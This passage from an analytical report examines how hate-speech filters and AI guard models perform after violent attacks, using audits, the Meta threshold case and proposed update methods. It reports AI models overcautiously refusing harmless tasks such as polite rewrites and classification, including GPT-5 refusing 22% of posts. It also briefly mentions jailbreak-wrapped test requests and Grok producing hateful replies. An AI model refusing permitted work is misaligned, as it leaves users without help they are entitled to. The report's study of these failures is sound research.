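However, this protection depends on the model. Perspective wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless texts from GPT-3.5 and 54% of those from GPT-4, partly because GPT-4's contained much more swearing. Replacing one model with another could affect an output filter more than an attack does.

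*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026), a replication, supports the main comparison. OpenAI's current moderation model got an F1 score of 0.84 on the original study's model-written texts, against 0.52 on human-written posts. Part of that gap may come from the thresholds, which the researchers chose to maximise each detector's F1 score, apparently on the model-written texts. Neither study included prompts about a recent event, so the results show how well filters work on a model's usual style, not on what it writes after an attack.

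Filters can also miss factual errors in plainly worded replies. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT whether Hamas had burned babies in the October 7 attack. ChatGPT denied that there was credible information, which ADL says contradicted verified reports that Hamas had murdered babies. ADL also asked about beheadings, which journalists had not been able to confirm, so some of the denials may have been reasonable. But if a model denies an atrocity because it has no information about it, the reply contains no slur or code word, and a filter trained before the attack lacks the facts needed to recognise the denial.

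Web search can give the model information about recent events it lacks, but it can also expose the model to new language. After October 7, the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, published an answer from a search-connected chatbot. The answer mentioned more than two weeks of retaliatory airstrikes and read much like a news summary. News sites tend to use standard wording, but if the search returned forum posts instead, the model could repeat a rumour or code word from the same day.

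### When the model refuses first

A hateful request has to get past the prompt filter, the model's refusals and the output filter before the user receives a hateful reply. The invented numbers below show why it matters whether these three safeguards fail together, assuming that the model writes something hateful whenever it does not refuse.

| | Before the attack | After: only the prompt filter gets worse | After: all three get worse |
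|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the prompt filter catches | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Requests that reach the model | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of these the model refuses | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Hateful replies the model writes | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| Share the output filter catches | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Hateful replies that reach the user | 4 | 6 | 48 |

In the middle column, the prompt filter misses 50% more requests, but only two more hateful replies reach users. In the last column, 12 times as many hateful replies reach users, although the prompt filter is no worse than in the middle column. The last column is plausible if the requests contain a code word that is new to the model and both filters. Developers often build guard models from general models, so a filter and the model it protects may have training data that ends at about the same date. However, a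 model that doesn't understand the code word may also write a harmless reply by mistake.

Some current models refuse consistently in simple tests. Becker and colleagues sent each of nine models 1,836 requests, two thirds of which used one of two known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b wrote nothing that the researchers' labelling model counted as hate, while Mistral-7B wrote 1,253 texts that it did. An operator running a model like Mistral-7B depends almost entirely on the filters, so a drop in their recall would matter much more for that operator.

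The perfect results are weak evidence of how models would handle new language. GPT-5-nano gave 315 harmless answers and refused nearly everything else. The test included 306 positive or neutral requests without a jailbreak, so the model seems to have answered those and refused almost anything inside a jailbreak, harmless or not. The jailbreaks came from earlier research and the requests named each group openly, so a model would probably find a nickname coined this week harder to recognise.

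A developer's choices can also make a model hateful. Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler" in its replies, according to an article in the journal Digital Hate Review. While such a fault lasts, the output filter has to catch hate that the model would not normally write.

### AI-made hate after attacks

Some people use generative AI to make hateful material about an event while it is in the news. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 AI-made posts on five social media platforms from January 2025 to February 2026. CyberWell classed 21.2% of them as violent rhetoric tied to events, which it says users produced immediately after antisemitic attacks or during conflicts. These posts included songs and realistic images that glorified the violence. One song celebrating missile strikes on Tel Aviv spread during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and makes up a significant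 share of the collection.

Most of this material was not text. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube accounted for 79.2% of the posts, and CyberWell names the video generators Sora and Veo and the music generator Suno as examples of the tools used. A text filter can check prompts and lyrics, but a video prompt may describe only a man chasing coins, while viewers see a hateful stereotype in the finished scene.

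CyberWell also describes a joke that moved from text to video. Users had been mocking Jewish claims to the land of Israel in comment sections with the phrase "promised 3,000 years ago". From July 2025, they used Veo to turn the joke into videos, which others then posted in comments to mock victims of attacks. A filter trained to detect the phrase might still miss a video prompt that described the joke in other words.

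CyberWell, an advocacy group, searched specifically for antisemitic material, so the 21.2% is a share of what it found, not of all AI-made hate. It also reports that content glorifying, justifying or calling for violence was more than twice as common in this collection as in its 2025 collection of antisemitic posts. The difference could reflect what people make with AI, or it could arise because this collection includes one popular song about a war.

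The collection contains only public posts, so it leaves out anything users kept in their chats and any requests that a model or filter blocked. It shows that some event-driven hate gets past AI tools' safeguards or is made with tools that have few safeguards. It can't show whether safeguards worked less well after an attack, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts were blocked.

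### Who has the missing data

The missing evidence is a set of prompts and replies from before and after an attack, including those the filter blocked or the model refused, with the filter's scores. No developer appears to have published test results from such data or said how much its hate filter depends on knowledge of current events.

Companies that run chatbots could build such a set from their logs, subject to their privacy rules. Hicke and Tomlinson, for example, studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, a period that includes the killing of three girls in Southport, England, in July and the anti-immigrant riots that followed. False rumours that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker helped to start the riots. Microsoft can't release the conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson analysed them in secure systems and reported only averages over more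 than 200 users. Microsoft could report recall and false positive rates for its hate filter in the same way.

Grok's prompts and replies on X are public, so outsiders can use them as a partial substitute. Bobek and colleagues' sample covers the April 2025 attack on tourists in Kashmir and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and 6.3% of its prompts are in Hindi, but their study does not compare the weeks before and after these events. Wack and Warren's data begins on January 1, 2026, 18 days after the Bondi Beach attack. A new study would have to collect posts quickly, because 11.5% of the posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February were no longer available by August. Such a study could show whether hateful requests changed after an attack and how Grok answered them. Researchers would still need records from xAI, which runs Grok, to learn what the filter had blocked.

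## Wrongly blocked news, grief and counter-speech

After an attack, far more people than usual write about the targeted group, and most of them may mean it no harm, as happened on Twitter after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Reporters quote slurs from a gunman's posts, victims repeat what strangers shouted at them, and other people quote a hateful message to answer it. A filter that relies on slurs and group names will flag many of these messages. This is why the false positive rate rose in the worked example above, even though the filter had not changed.

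*Types of Racism and Twitter Users' Responses Amid the COVID-19 Outbreak* counted 298 tweets from early in the pandemic opposing anti-Chinese racism and 43 about activism against it. In one tweet, a user asked people to stop the "open hatred against Asians because of the #coronavirus". Because the tweet mentions a group, hatred and a disease, a classifier that only weighs words could easily mislabel it as abuse.

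### Using hateful words and quoting them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", and mentioning it, as in "The word 'bananas' has seven letters". Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, often has to mention hateful language. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested classifiers on hateful statements and on experts' replies to them.

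| | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hate wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged counter-speech, but it missed well over half of the hate.

The researchers also asked the GPT models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of replies when it answered this question correctly and 15.8% when it answered incorrectly. These figures also include replies to misinformation. Some replies may be hard to classify in every respect, but prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. The test probably understates the models' errors in one way, because people posting in anger or grief write less clearly than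 experts and often leave out quotation marks.

### Five commercial tools and eight groups

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of such errors in commercial tools. Between March and August 2024, the team sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four English datasets and compared eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Muslim, disabled and LGBTQIA+ people, and women. The table gives results for two of the datasets: Civil Comments, which has longer comments, and HateXplain, whose posts are short and often openly hateful.

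| | Civil Comments, wrongly flagged | Civil Comments, wrongly passed | HateXplain, wrongly flagged | HateXplain, wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 44% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20% | 28% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 26% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 42% | 21% |

These rates overstate the errors to expect in ordinary traffic, since research datasets contain many borderline texts. They also depend heavily on the material. Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of harmless texts in one dataset and 42% in the other. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of subtle hate, it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

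Google's tool had the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts were false alarms. Part of the problem may be how the researchers combined the tool's scores. The tool has categories for subjects such as religion and war as well as for insults, and the researchers used the highest score among the categories they thought matched each dataset. An operator could make a similar mistake in a crisis by blocking any text about war, which would include news reports.

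Hartmann and colleagues swapped one word at a time to test whether group names themselves cause false alarms. "Being Christian is fun" scored an average of 0.36 across the five tools, "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42. Replacing "straight" with "gay" had a much larger effect, raising scores by an average of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, that would be enough to block a harmless sentence that otherwise scored 0.3. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's tool was the least sensitive to such swaps. The number of false alarms after an attack may therefore depend on who the victims are, and a shooting at a gay club could cause more false alarms than one at a Latino festival.

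The team also estimated how much each word contributed to the tools' mistakes and sorted a sample of 928 false alarms by cause. Three of the causes are especially relevant to a crisis.

| Share of each tool's false alarms | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of hateful events or topics | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
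| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |

Together they account for 31% (Perspective) to 62% (Google) of false alarms. Words such as "Israeli" and "Chinese" also made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, and both became much more common in the news during the crises described earlier. The coders judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful, contrary to the dataset's labels.

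The audit describes the tools as they were in 2024. OpenAI released a new moderation model a month after the tests ended, and the Microsoft product has different categories from the Azure OpenAI filter. The exact rates are therefore out of date, but guard models can make the same kind of mistake.

### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

A member of a group under attack may use a reclaimed slur to express pride or solidarity. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every hostile one, so it seems to have reacted only to the slur. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and it may do better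 on those.

Google's guard model ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. An operator who made this change would block fewer harmless posts but miss more abuse. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests, however, that the sentence may have helped a little.

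People in the affected communities often disagree too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 annotators judged posts containing slurs used against their own communities. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some members of the group would therefore also have objected to some of the posts that seem to be a filter's false alarms.

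### Telling the model who wrote a post

Knowing the author can help a reader tell a report of hate from an expression of it. For example, the German weekly *Jüdische Allgemeine* often describes antisemitic incidents but is very unlikely to endorse them. In their study of German posts around October 7, Wiedemann and Wehrend therefore ran each model twice, once with the text alone and once with the author's or channel's name added. They write that this information "drastically reduces false positives", but their results show a smaller effect. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published scores.

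| | Precision, text only | Precision, with author | False positive rate, text only | False positive rate, with author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70b (2024) | 68% | 72% | about 23% | about 20% |
| DeepSeek-r1 14b (2025) | 68% | 71% | about 17% | about 16% |
| gpt-oss 120b (2025) | 74% | 74% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Gemma 4 31b (2026) | 87% | 86% | about 7% | about 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27b (2026) | 86% | 83% | about 7% | about 9% |

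Giving Llama 3.3 the name of each post's author prevented about 20 false alarms among roughly 500 harmless posts. Some older models gained mainly in recall. Qwen 3 32b, for example, caught 86% of antisemitic posts instead of 78%, with no change in precision. The newest models gained almost nothing. Wiedemann and Wehrend suggest that these models can recognise neutral reporting or criticism from the text alone. Choosing a newer model made far more difference than adding the name. Gemma 4 31b without author names had about a third as many false alarms as Llama 3.3 with them.

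This is encouraging for chatbots, where a filter often has no information about who wrote the text a user pastes in. However, the newest models may recognise reports about the attack partly because their training data included such reports.

### Languages with weaker tools

Filters can make both kinds of error more often in languages where developers have less data. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built a hate-speech detector from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lists of derogatory terms, and tested it on 1,600 human-labelled posts. They instructed the model to treat quotations as harmless. Precision was 96% in French and 92% in English but only 75% in Greek, while recall was about 90% in all three.

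The team aimed for a roughly equal number of hateful and harmless posts. Assuming that balance held in each language, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless posts in French, 8% in English and 31% in Greek. A much smaller model adapted to Greek had a precision of 82% but caught slightly less hate. An operator with many Greek users might therefore do better with a specialised model than a larger general one.

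Arabic posts about the Bondi Beach attack show the opposite error, in which hateful content stays online. For *Undermoderated and Overlooked*, Wetchy (2026) searched X and TikTok immediately after the attack and again in early February. A post on X that called the younger gunman a hero was still online on February 1, seven weeks after the attack. Some users had put a slash into the Arabic word for Jews or changed its spelling, probably to avoid moderation, but many made no attempt to hide their meaning. Wetchy picked the posts by hand, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how much Arabic hate the platforms missed. It also doesn't show whether a classifier failed, since a platform may have no classifier for Arabic or may ignore its flags.

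Many other Arabic posts called the man who stopped one of the attackers a "hero" and pointed out that he was Muslim. These posts use the same hashtag, mention the same religion and contain the same word of praise as posts that celebrate the killings. A keyword rule strict enough to catch the posts celebrating the killings would also remove the posts praising the man, hiding a message that might calm hostility between the two communities.

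### What a chatbot's user loses

If a platform wrongly removes a post about an attack, readers can usually find the same news in other posts, but when a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks a request, the user gets no answer, perhaps only an error message. They may be asking whether it is safe to visit a synagogue tonight, what the word painted on a neighbour's door means, or how to answer a relative who blames all Muslims. Most people can reword the question or look elsewhere, but someone who is frightened may give up or turn to a forum full of rumours. Nobody else sees the block, so the operator may also receive few complaints.

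Some evidence of wrongful blocking comes from tests of models' own refusals, before any separate filter acts. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine chat models to rewrite hateful texts politely while keeping the meaning, a harmless task that a moderator or a person drafting a calm reply might need. The models refused in 3% to 32% of answers, depending on the model and dataset, counting answers that contained a moral lecture as refusals. Rates were highest for HateXplain, where texts name groups especially often. Swear words mattered less, appearing in only about a fifth of the refused texts from that dataset.

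Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refused texts by its share of all texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender. Wars and terrorist attacks tend to draw attention to nationality and religion, so wrong refusals may increase when more people need this kind of help. The other languages tested included German, Korean and Chinese, and most had lower refusal rates than English. Most of the nine models tested are now old.

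Newer models can still refuse too readily. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), GPT-5 was asked only whether posts combining images and text were hateful, and it refused to judge 22% of them. The refused posts included satire and condemnations of hate. An operator who uses such a model as a filter has to decide how to handle the messages it refuses to judge, because blocking them all would stop harmless ones and passing them all would let hate through.

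*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refuse malicious prompts at different rates depending on the group attacked. The same model could therefore block legitimate questions about one group while allowing attacks on another.

### Which error matters more in a crisis

The argument for worrying more about missed hate is that it can do serious harm. A user who is wrongly blocked can often ask again, but a rumour or a call for revenge can help to start a riot, as in Southport. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people who see hate against them go unpunished may feel unsafe and leave a platform. Meta's decision to lower some of its removal thresholds after October 7 fits this view, since the company accepted more wrongful removals to catch more violations.

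False alarms affect many of the people a hate filter is supposed to protect, because they are the most likely to describe the abuse, quote it or ask what it means. Gligorić and colleagues add that counter-speech helps to reduce abuse, so a filter that blocks it can leave more hate unanswered.

The design of a chatbot strengthens the second argument. Either filter or the model's own refusals can stop hate, but any of the three can also stop a harmless request. Suppose each wrongly stops 2% of the harmless requests that reach it. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of harmless requests. If all three make the same mistakes, they block 2%. Adding another safeguard therefore tends to reduce missed hate and increase wrongful blocks.

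An operator can turn a view about the two errors into a threshold. If a filter's scores are true probabilities, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than a 20% chance of being hateful, but if the false alarm is four times as harmful, the threshold should be 80%. Because these harms vary with the kind of request, a single threshold for all of them is hard to defend. Missing a request for a hundred versions of a post calling for revenge could do a lot of damage, especially if the model rarely refuses. Missing a hostile user's question about what a slur means would do less, because an accurate answer gives them little they could use to hurt anyone.

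## Updating a filter in the first days of a crisis

An operator first has to notice that a filter is getting worse. Users who are wrongly blocked sometimes complain, but a user who asks for a hateful post and gets one has no reason to. The operator therefore finds missed hate speech only if someone reads and labels messages that the filter passed.

### How many labels it takes to see a fall in recall

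Suppose recall has fallen from 80% to 70%, as in the worked example above. The operator compares hateful messages from before and after the attack, accepts a 5% risk of a false alert when recall has not changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of hateful messages needed from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

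At 2% prevalence, finding 290 hateful messages means reading about 14,500 random ones, a day's work for ten people at 20 seconds per message. If prevalence before the attack was 0.5%, the earlier sample has to be four times as large, though the operator can label it in advance. An operator who already knows from a large test that recall was 80% before the attack needs only about 137 hateful messages from after it, which means reading about 6,850 random ones.

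Larger drops in the share of hateful messages a filter catches are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 36 hateful messages from each period, or about 1,800 randomly sampled messages per period if 2% are hateful. An operator could therefore notice a drop that large within hours, but might not detect a ten-point drop until the crisis had passed.

A language model can do some of the reading. When Nandwana and colleagues checked GPT-4o against expert labels for every kind of harm on Roblox, it caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless examples. At those rates, it would flag about 1,600 of the 14,500 messages, and people would have to check only those. But the 10% of hate that it missed might well be the same new hate that the filter missed, and the operator would then overestimate the filter's recall.

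### Sampling by score

The operator can also save work by sampling some messages more heavily than others. This table uses the million messages from the last stage of the worked example and assumes that two thirds of the missed hate speech is among the 50,000 passed messages with the highest scores.

| | Messages | Hateful | Messages read | Hateful messages found | Messages that each one read stands for |
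|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29,680 | 14,000 | 500 | 236 | 59 |
| Passed, highest scores | 50,000 | 4,000 | 1,100 | 88 | 45 |
| Passed, all others | 920,320 | 2,000 | 3,400 | 7 | 271 |

Multiplying the number of hateful messages found in each row by the figure in the last column gives an estimate of all the hateful messages in that row, and these totals can be used to estimate recall. With these 5,000 labels, the recall estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 for 5,000 messages chosen at random.

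The bottom row limits the saving, because finding one more or one fewer hateful message there changes the estimate of recall by about a point. Reading that row's 3,400 messages to find seven is still worthwhile, because an overconfident filter may give messages containing a new code word a score close to zero, and the operator needs to know about those messages.

Measuring false alarms takes fewer labels because all of them are among the flagged messages. The 500 labels in the top row are enough to show that about half of the flagged messages are harmless.

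### Alarms that use no labels

Monitoring software can raise an alarm within minutes, but the alarm does not show what has changed. In the worked example, the number of flagged messages rises from 13,950 a day to 29,680. An unchanged filter would flag that many if hate had increased fivefold, or if hate had not increased and the false positive rate had risen to 2.6%, but neither happened in the example.

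Missed hate is even harder to detect. Suppose 10,000 messages contain a phrase coined that morning, and the filter gives each a score of 0.1. The phrase could be a slogan of mourning or a call for revenge. The texts and scores would be the same either way, and so would any alarm calculated from them. Only someone who knows what the phrase means can tell which it is. An alarm is still useful for deciding when to start labelling and which messages to read first.

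### Six ways to respond

No published study appears to have tested any of the following responses on labelled messages from before and after a violent event. The times are rough estimates and exclude the time it takes to notice the problem.

| Response | Time | What it needs | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Minutes | A decision | Hate that scores just below the threshold | Blocks more news, grief and counter-speech |
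| Add terms or examples | Minutes to a day | Someone who has found the new terms | Slurs and code words | Blocks harmless uses of the same words |
| Rewrite the policy | Hours | A filter that reads a written policy | Phrases and rumours that need explaining | One badly worded rule affects every message |
| Let the filter look things up | Seconds per message, once built | A search system or a store of current knowledge | Unfamiliar names and references | Slows replies and can bring in false rumours |
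| Add human review | Days to weeks | Trained reviewers | Wrongful blocks and unclear cases | Too slow for a live chat |
| Retrain | A day to several weeks | Labelled messages from the crisis | Kinds of hate that the filter does not recognise | Can fit the first days too closely |

### Lowering the threshold, as Meta did

Lowering the threshold is attractive on the first day because it requires no knowledge of what has changed. Suppose that, in the worked example, it raises recall from 70% back to 80% but also raises the false positive rate from 1.6% to 4%. The filter then catches 2,000 more hateful messages a day and blocks 23,520 more harmless ones, or about 12 for each additional hateful message caught. It still misses hateful messages that score near zero.

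After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, violent and graphic posts surged, and Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for hate speech, violence and incitement, bullying and harassment, and graphic content. The best public account comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's content decisions and can overturn them. It says the change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations while it was short of human reviewers, but also more likely to remove posts that broke no rule.

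The thresholds, which the Board's decisions do not give, come from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the system that hides hostile comments. The US senator Elizabeth Warren cited the report in a letter to Meta in December 2023. Meta normally hid a comment if the system estimated at least an 80% chance that it broke the rules. After the attack, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

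If those scores were true probabilities, then by the formula in the previous section, a threshold of 80% would treat a wrongly hidden comment as four times as harmful as a missed one. A threshold of 25% would treat a missed comment as three times as harmful as a wrongly hidden one.

Meta may instead have been adjusting for a rise in hate. If the odds that a comment was hateful had risen sixfold and nothing else had changed, a comment that the filter scored at 40% would have had an 80% chance of breaking the rules. To justify the 25% threshold in the same way, the odds would have had to rise twelvefold. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments in the region, but the share that was hateful may not have grown. With a lower threshold for one population, Meta could also hide a comment written in Ramallah but leave up the same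 comment written in Haifa.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes a wrongful removal. In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, with a caption condemning the attack. Meta's classifier for graphic content removed it. The user appealed, and an automated system rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. No one at Meta looked at the post until the Board selected the case. Meta then concluded that the video was borderline and should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

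The Board says the lower threshold may have made such errors worse. It may have made no difference in this case, since a score high enough to reject the appeal might also have exceeded the old threshold. The clearer problem is that the same classifier both removed the post and rejected the appeal. An operator who lowers a threshold therefore needs an appeal route that does not rely on the same score. A chatbot that returns only an error message may have no appeal route.

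Meta limited the damage by not counting strikes against users' accounts when its systems automatically removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules. The Oversight Board welcomed this but found it insufficient, because people still could not share information about possible war crimes. The Board accepted that a company may temporarily restrict more speech in a crisis, but on December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack, Meta had still not restored the old thresholds.

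Nobody outside Meta can say how many posts the lower thresholds wrongly removed or how much hate they caught. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it calls censorship, nearly all involving content that supported Palestinians, but warns that these cases may not be representative. Its count also does not separate cases caused by the lower thresholds from those with other causes. The Board urged Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed. Those figures would roughly measure wrongful removals, but not how much hate the filter missed.

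### Adding terms and examples

A blocklist takes effect at once, but Microsoft notes that its own matches only exact text, so changing one letter is enough to get past it. Microsoft therefore also offers a custom filter for emerging incidents. According to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, an operator describes the incident and supplies a few examples, and the service starts to detect similar content. It uses embeddings to compare meaning rather than wording. A slower version trains a classifier on at least 50 examples and puts it into service within 24 hours.

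In a filter that matches by meaning, a post that celebrates a shooting and a post that mourns it may have similar embeddings, because both mention the same place, date, weapon and group of victims. An operator who supplies only hateful examples could therefore block condolences, and should test the new category on news reports and messages of grief before switching it on.

Someone still has to find the terms, though part of the search can be automated. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) merged six public lists of abusive words and cleaned them down to 749 terms. They then used word embeddings to find words that appear in similar contexts, checked every candidate by hand, and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. The longest resulting list had 1,433 terms. If the 36% applies to that list, people read about 1,070 candidates to add 684 terms, which a small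 team could do in a day.

While cleaning the public lists, the team removed "India", which one list included as a slur. If the team had kept it, the search for similar words would have returned the names of other countries, and a filter updated with those names during a war would block much of the news.

Ali and colleagues motivate their work by reporting that accuracy dropped from 90% to 76% when they ran older classifiers on newer posts. Time is an unlikely cause, because the classifiers come from a collection published in 2017 and the "newer" posts date from 2016 and 2017. The two collections also differ in how researchers chose and labelled the posts, and those differences can easily produce a drop of that size.

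The effect of the longer list on simple classifiers was mixed:

| | Precision on hate | Recall on hate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 749 terms | 74% | 74% |
| Random forest, 1,433 terms | 86% | 93% |
| Support vector machine, 749 terms | 69% | 77% |
| Support vector machine, 1,433 terms | 90% | 70% |

With the longer list, one design caught far more hate and the other caught less. The paper reports exactly the same scores for the support vector machine with 1,433 terms as for the random forest with a different list, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.

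For classifiers based on BERT, adding a list improved accuracy more than updating it did. The version trained on HateXplain averaged 82% accuracy over six test sets without a list and 89% with either the old or the new one. Detoxify, another BERT-based classifier, had a more evenly split gain, from 84% without a list to 87% with the old one and 89% with the new one.

Ali and colleagues also ran their system and an existing moderation service on 76,378 random Twitter posts from 2021 and 2022. Both flagged 598 posts. The new system alone flagged another 65, many of them for recent words, and the service alone flagged another 80. One of the 65 was "typical sigma behavior", which is hard to call hate speech. Nobody can calculate recall without labels for the other posts, and because the posts came from 100 scattered dates, the test does not measure performance during any particular event.

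Hostile users can also exploit automatic updating. If they flood a platform with abuse that uses a harmless word, such as the name of a charity for the victims, the word will begin to resemble a slur in the data. Ali and colleagues argue that their method exposes such campaigns, as it might have done with the product names that users turned into code words in 2016. That is true if a person reviews the result, but a system that added the word automatically would block posts that name the charity.

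### Rewriting the policy

With a filter that works from a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a rule change takes hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI already works this way internally. It often launches a new model under strict policies and relaxes them as it learns about real use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Starting strict and relaxing later would also suit a crisis. However, this kind of safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches.

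These filters do not follow policies perfectly. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5. The test used several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right, so the scores understate accuracy on a single policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. Still, an operator who adds an emergency rule to a long policy should check that the old rules work as before.

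Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained RSafe, a guard model, to handle rules it had not seen in training. The model reads a list of forbidden categories, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Training rewarded correct verdicts in the right format and required no labelled reasoning. It covered 18 categories, and an operator can add others later. In one example, a user asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard model with no category for copyright passes this as safe, while RSafe can catch it once the operator adds the category. Zheng and colleagues report that RSafe outperforms conventionally trained guard models on new categories and on jailbreaks.

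Adding a new category to a filter is a different problem from catching new hate, though. The rules already ban verbal attacks on a religion before a violent attack happens. Afterwards, the filter lacks information about who the suspect is, which rumour is false, and what "another one" means under the suspect's name. The operator would have to write these facts into the policy, along with exceptions for people who quote the phrase or ask about it. Neither OpenAI's test nor the one for RSafe measures how much such additions help. The Roblox test set comes a little closer, since 97 of its 2,872 examples fall under "Real-World Sensitive Events". But staff wrote the prompts to attack a model, and the set does not compare the days before and after any event.

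Deciding what the new rule should be can take longer than installing it. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision documents one such change. Meta's rules banned footage of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even in posts condemning the attack. In the first week, the ban protected hostages from humiliation and kept Hamas from spreading its own videos. Then families began to share the footage to plead for the hostages' release, and others used it to answer people who denied the attack. Around October 20, Meta began to allow such posts behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to all accounts on November 16, for new posts only, and told the public on December 5.

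The Oversight Board agreed with the original ban but found that Meta should have changed course sooner. Meta left a four-week gap between the two groups of users because it did not know whether it had enough reviewers to tell condemnation from celebration. A model that reads policies might have helped make that distinction, at least in the captions.

### Letting the filter look things up

A filter could search for an unfamiliar name or phrase before it classifies a message, so that it doesn't depend on an operator to write the facts down first. This would help most with messages like "another one". A detector built from a language model can take the search results as extra text, so it needs no retraining.

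Search results will only be as good as what people have published by then. An hour after an attack, a search for a new nickname may find nothing, and a search for the gunman may find the rumour that he was an Israeli called David Cohen. A filter that relied on that result could classify a message spreading the rumour as a statement of fact. The operator also has to decide whether to send parts of a private conversation to a search engine, and every search delays the reply. Searching only when a message contains an unknown term would reduce the number of searches but miss familiar words with new meanings.

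A stored collection of knowledge avoids the privacy problem and is faster. In *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues used language models to extract information about toxic language and organise it into a network of linked facts. Their system, MetaTox, retrieves the relevant facts for each message and gives them to the model that judges it. They designed it to reduce both missed toxicity and excessive flagging by language models. A stored collection makes updates easier, but at the onset of a crisis it is as out of date as any other training data until someone adds the new facts.

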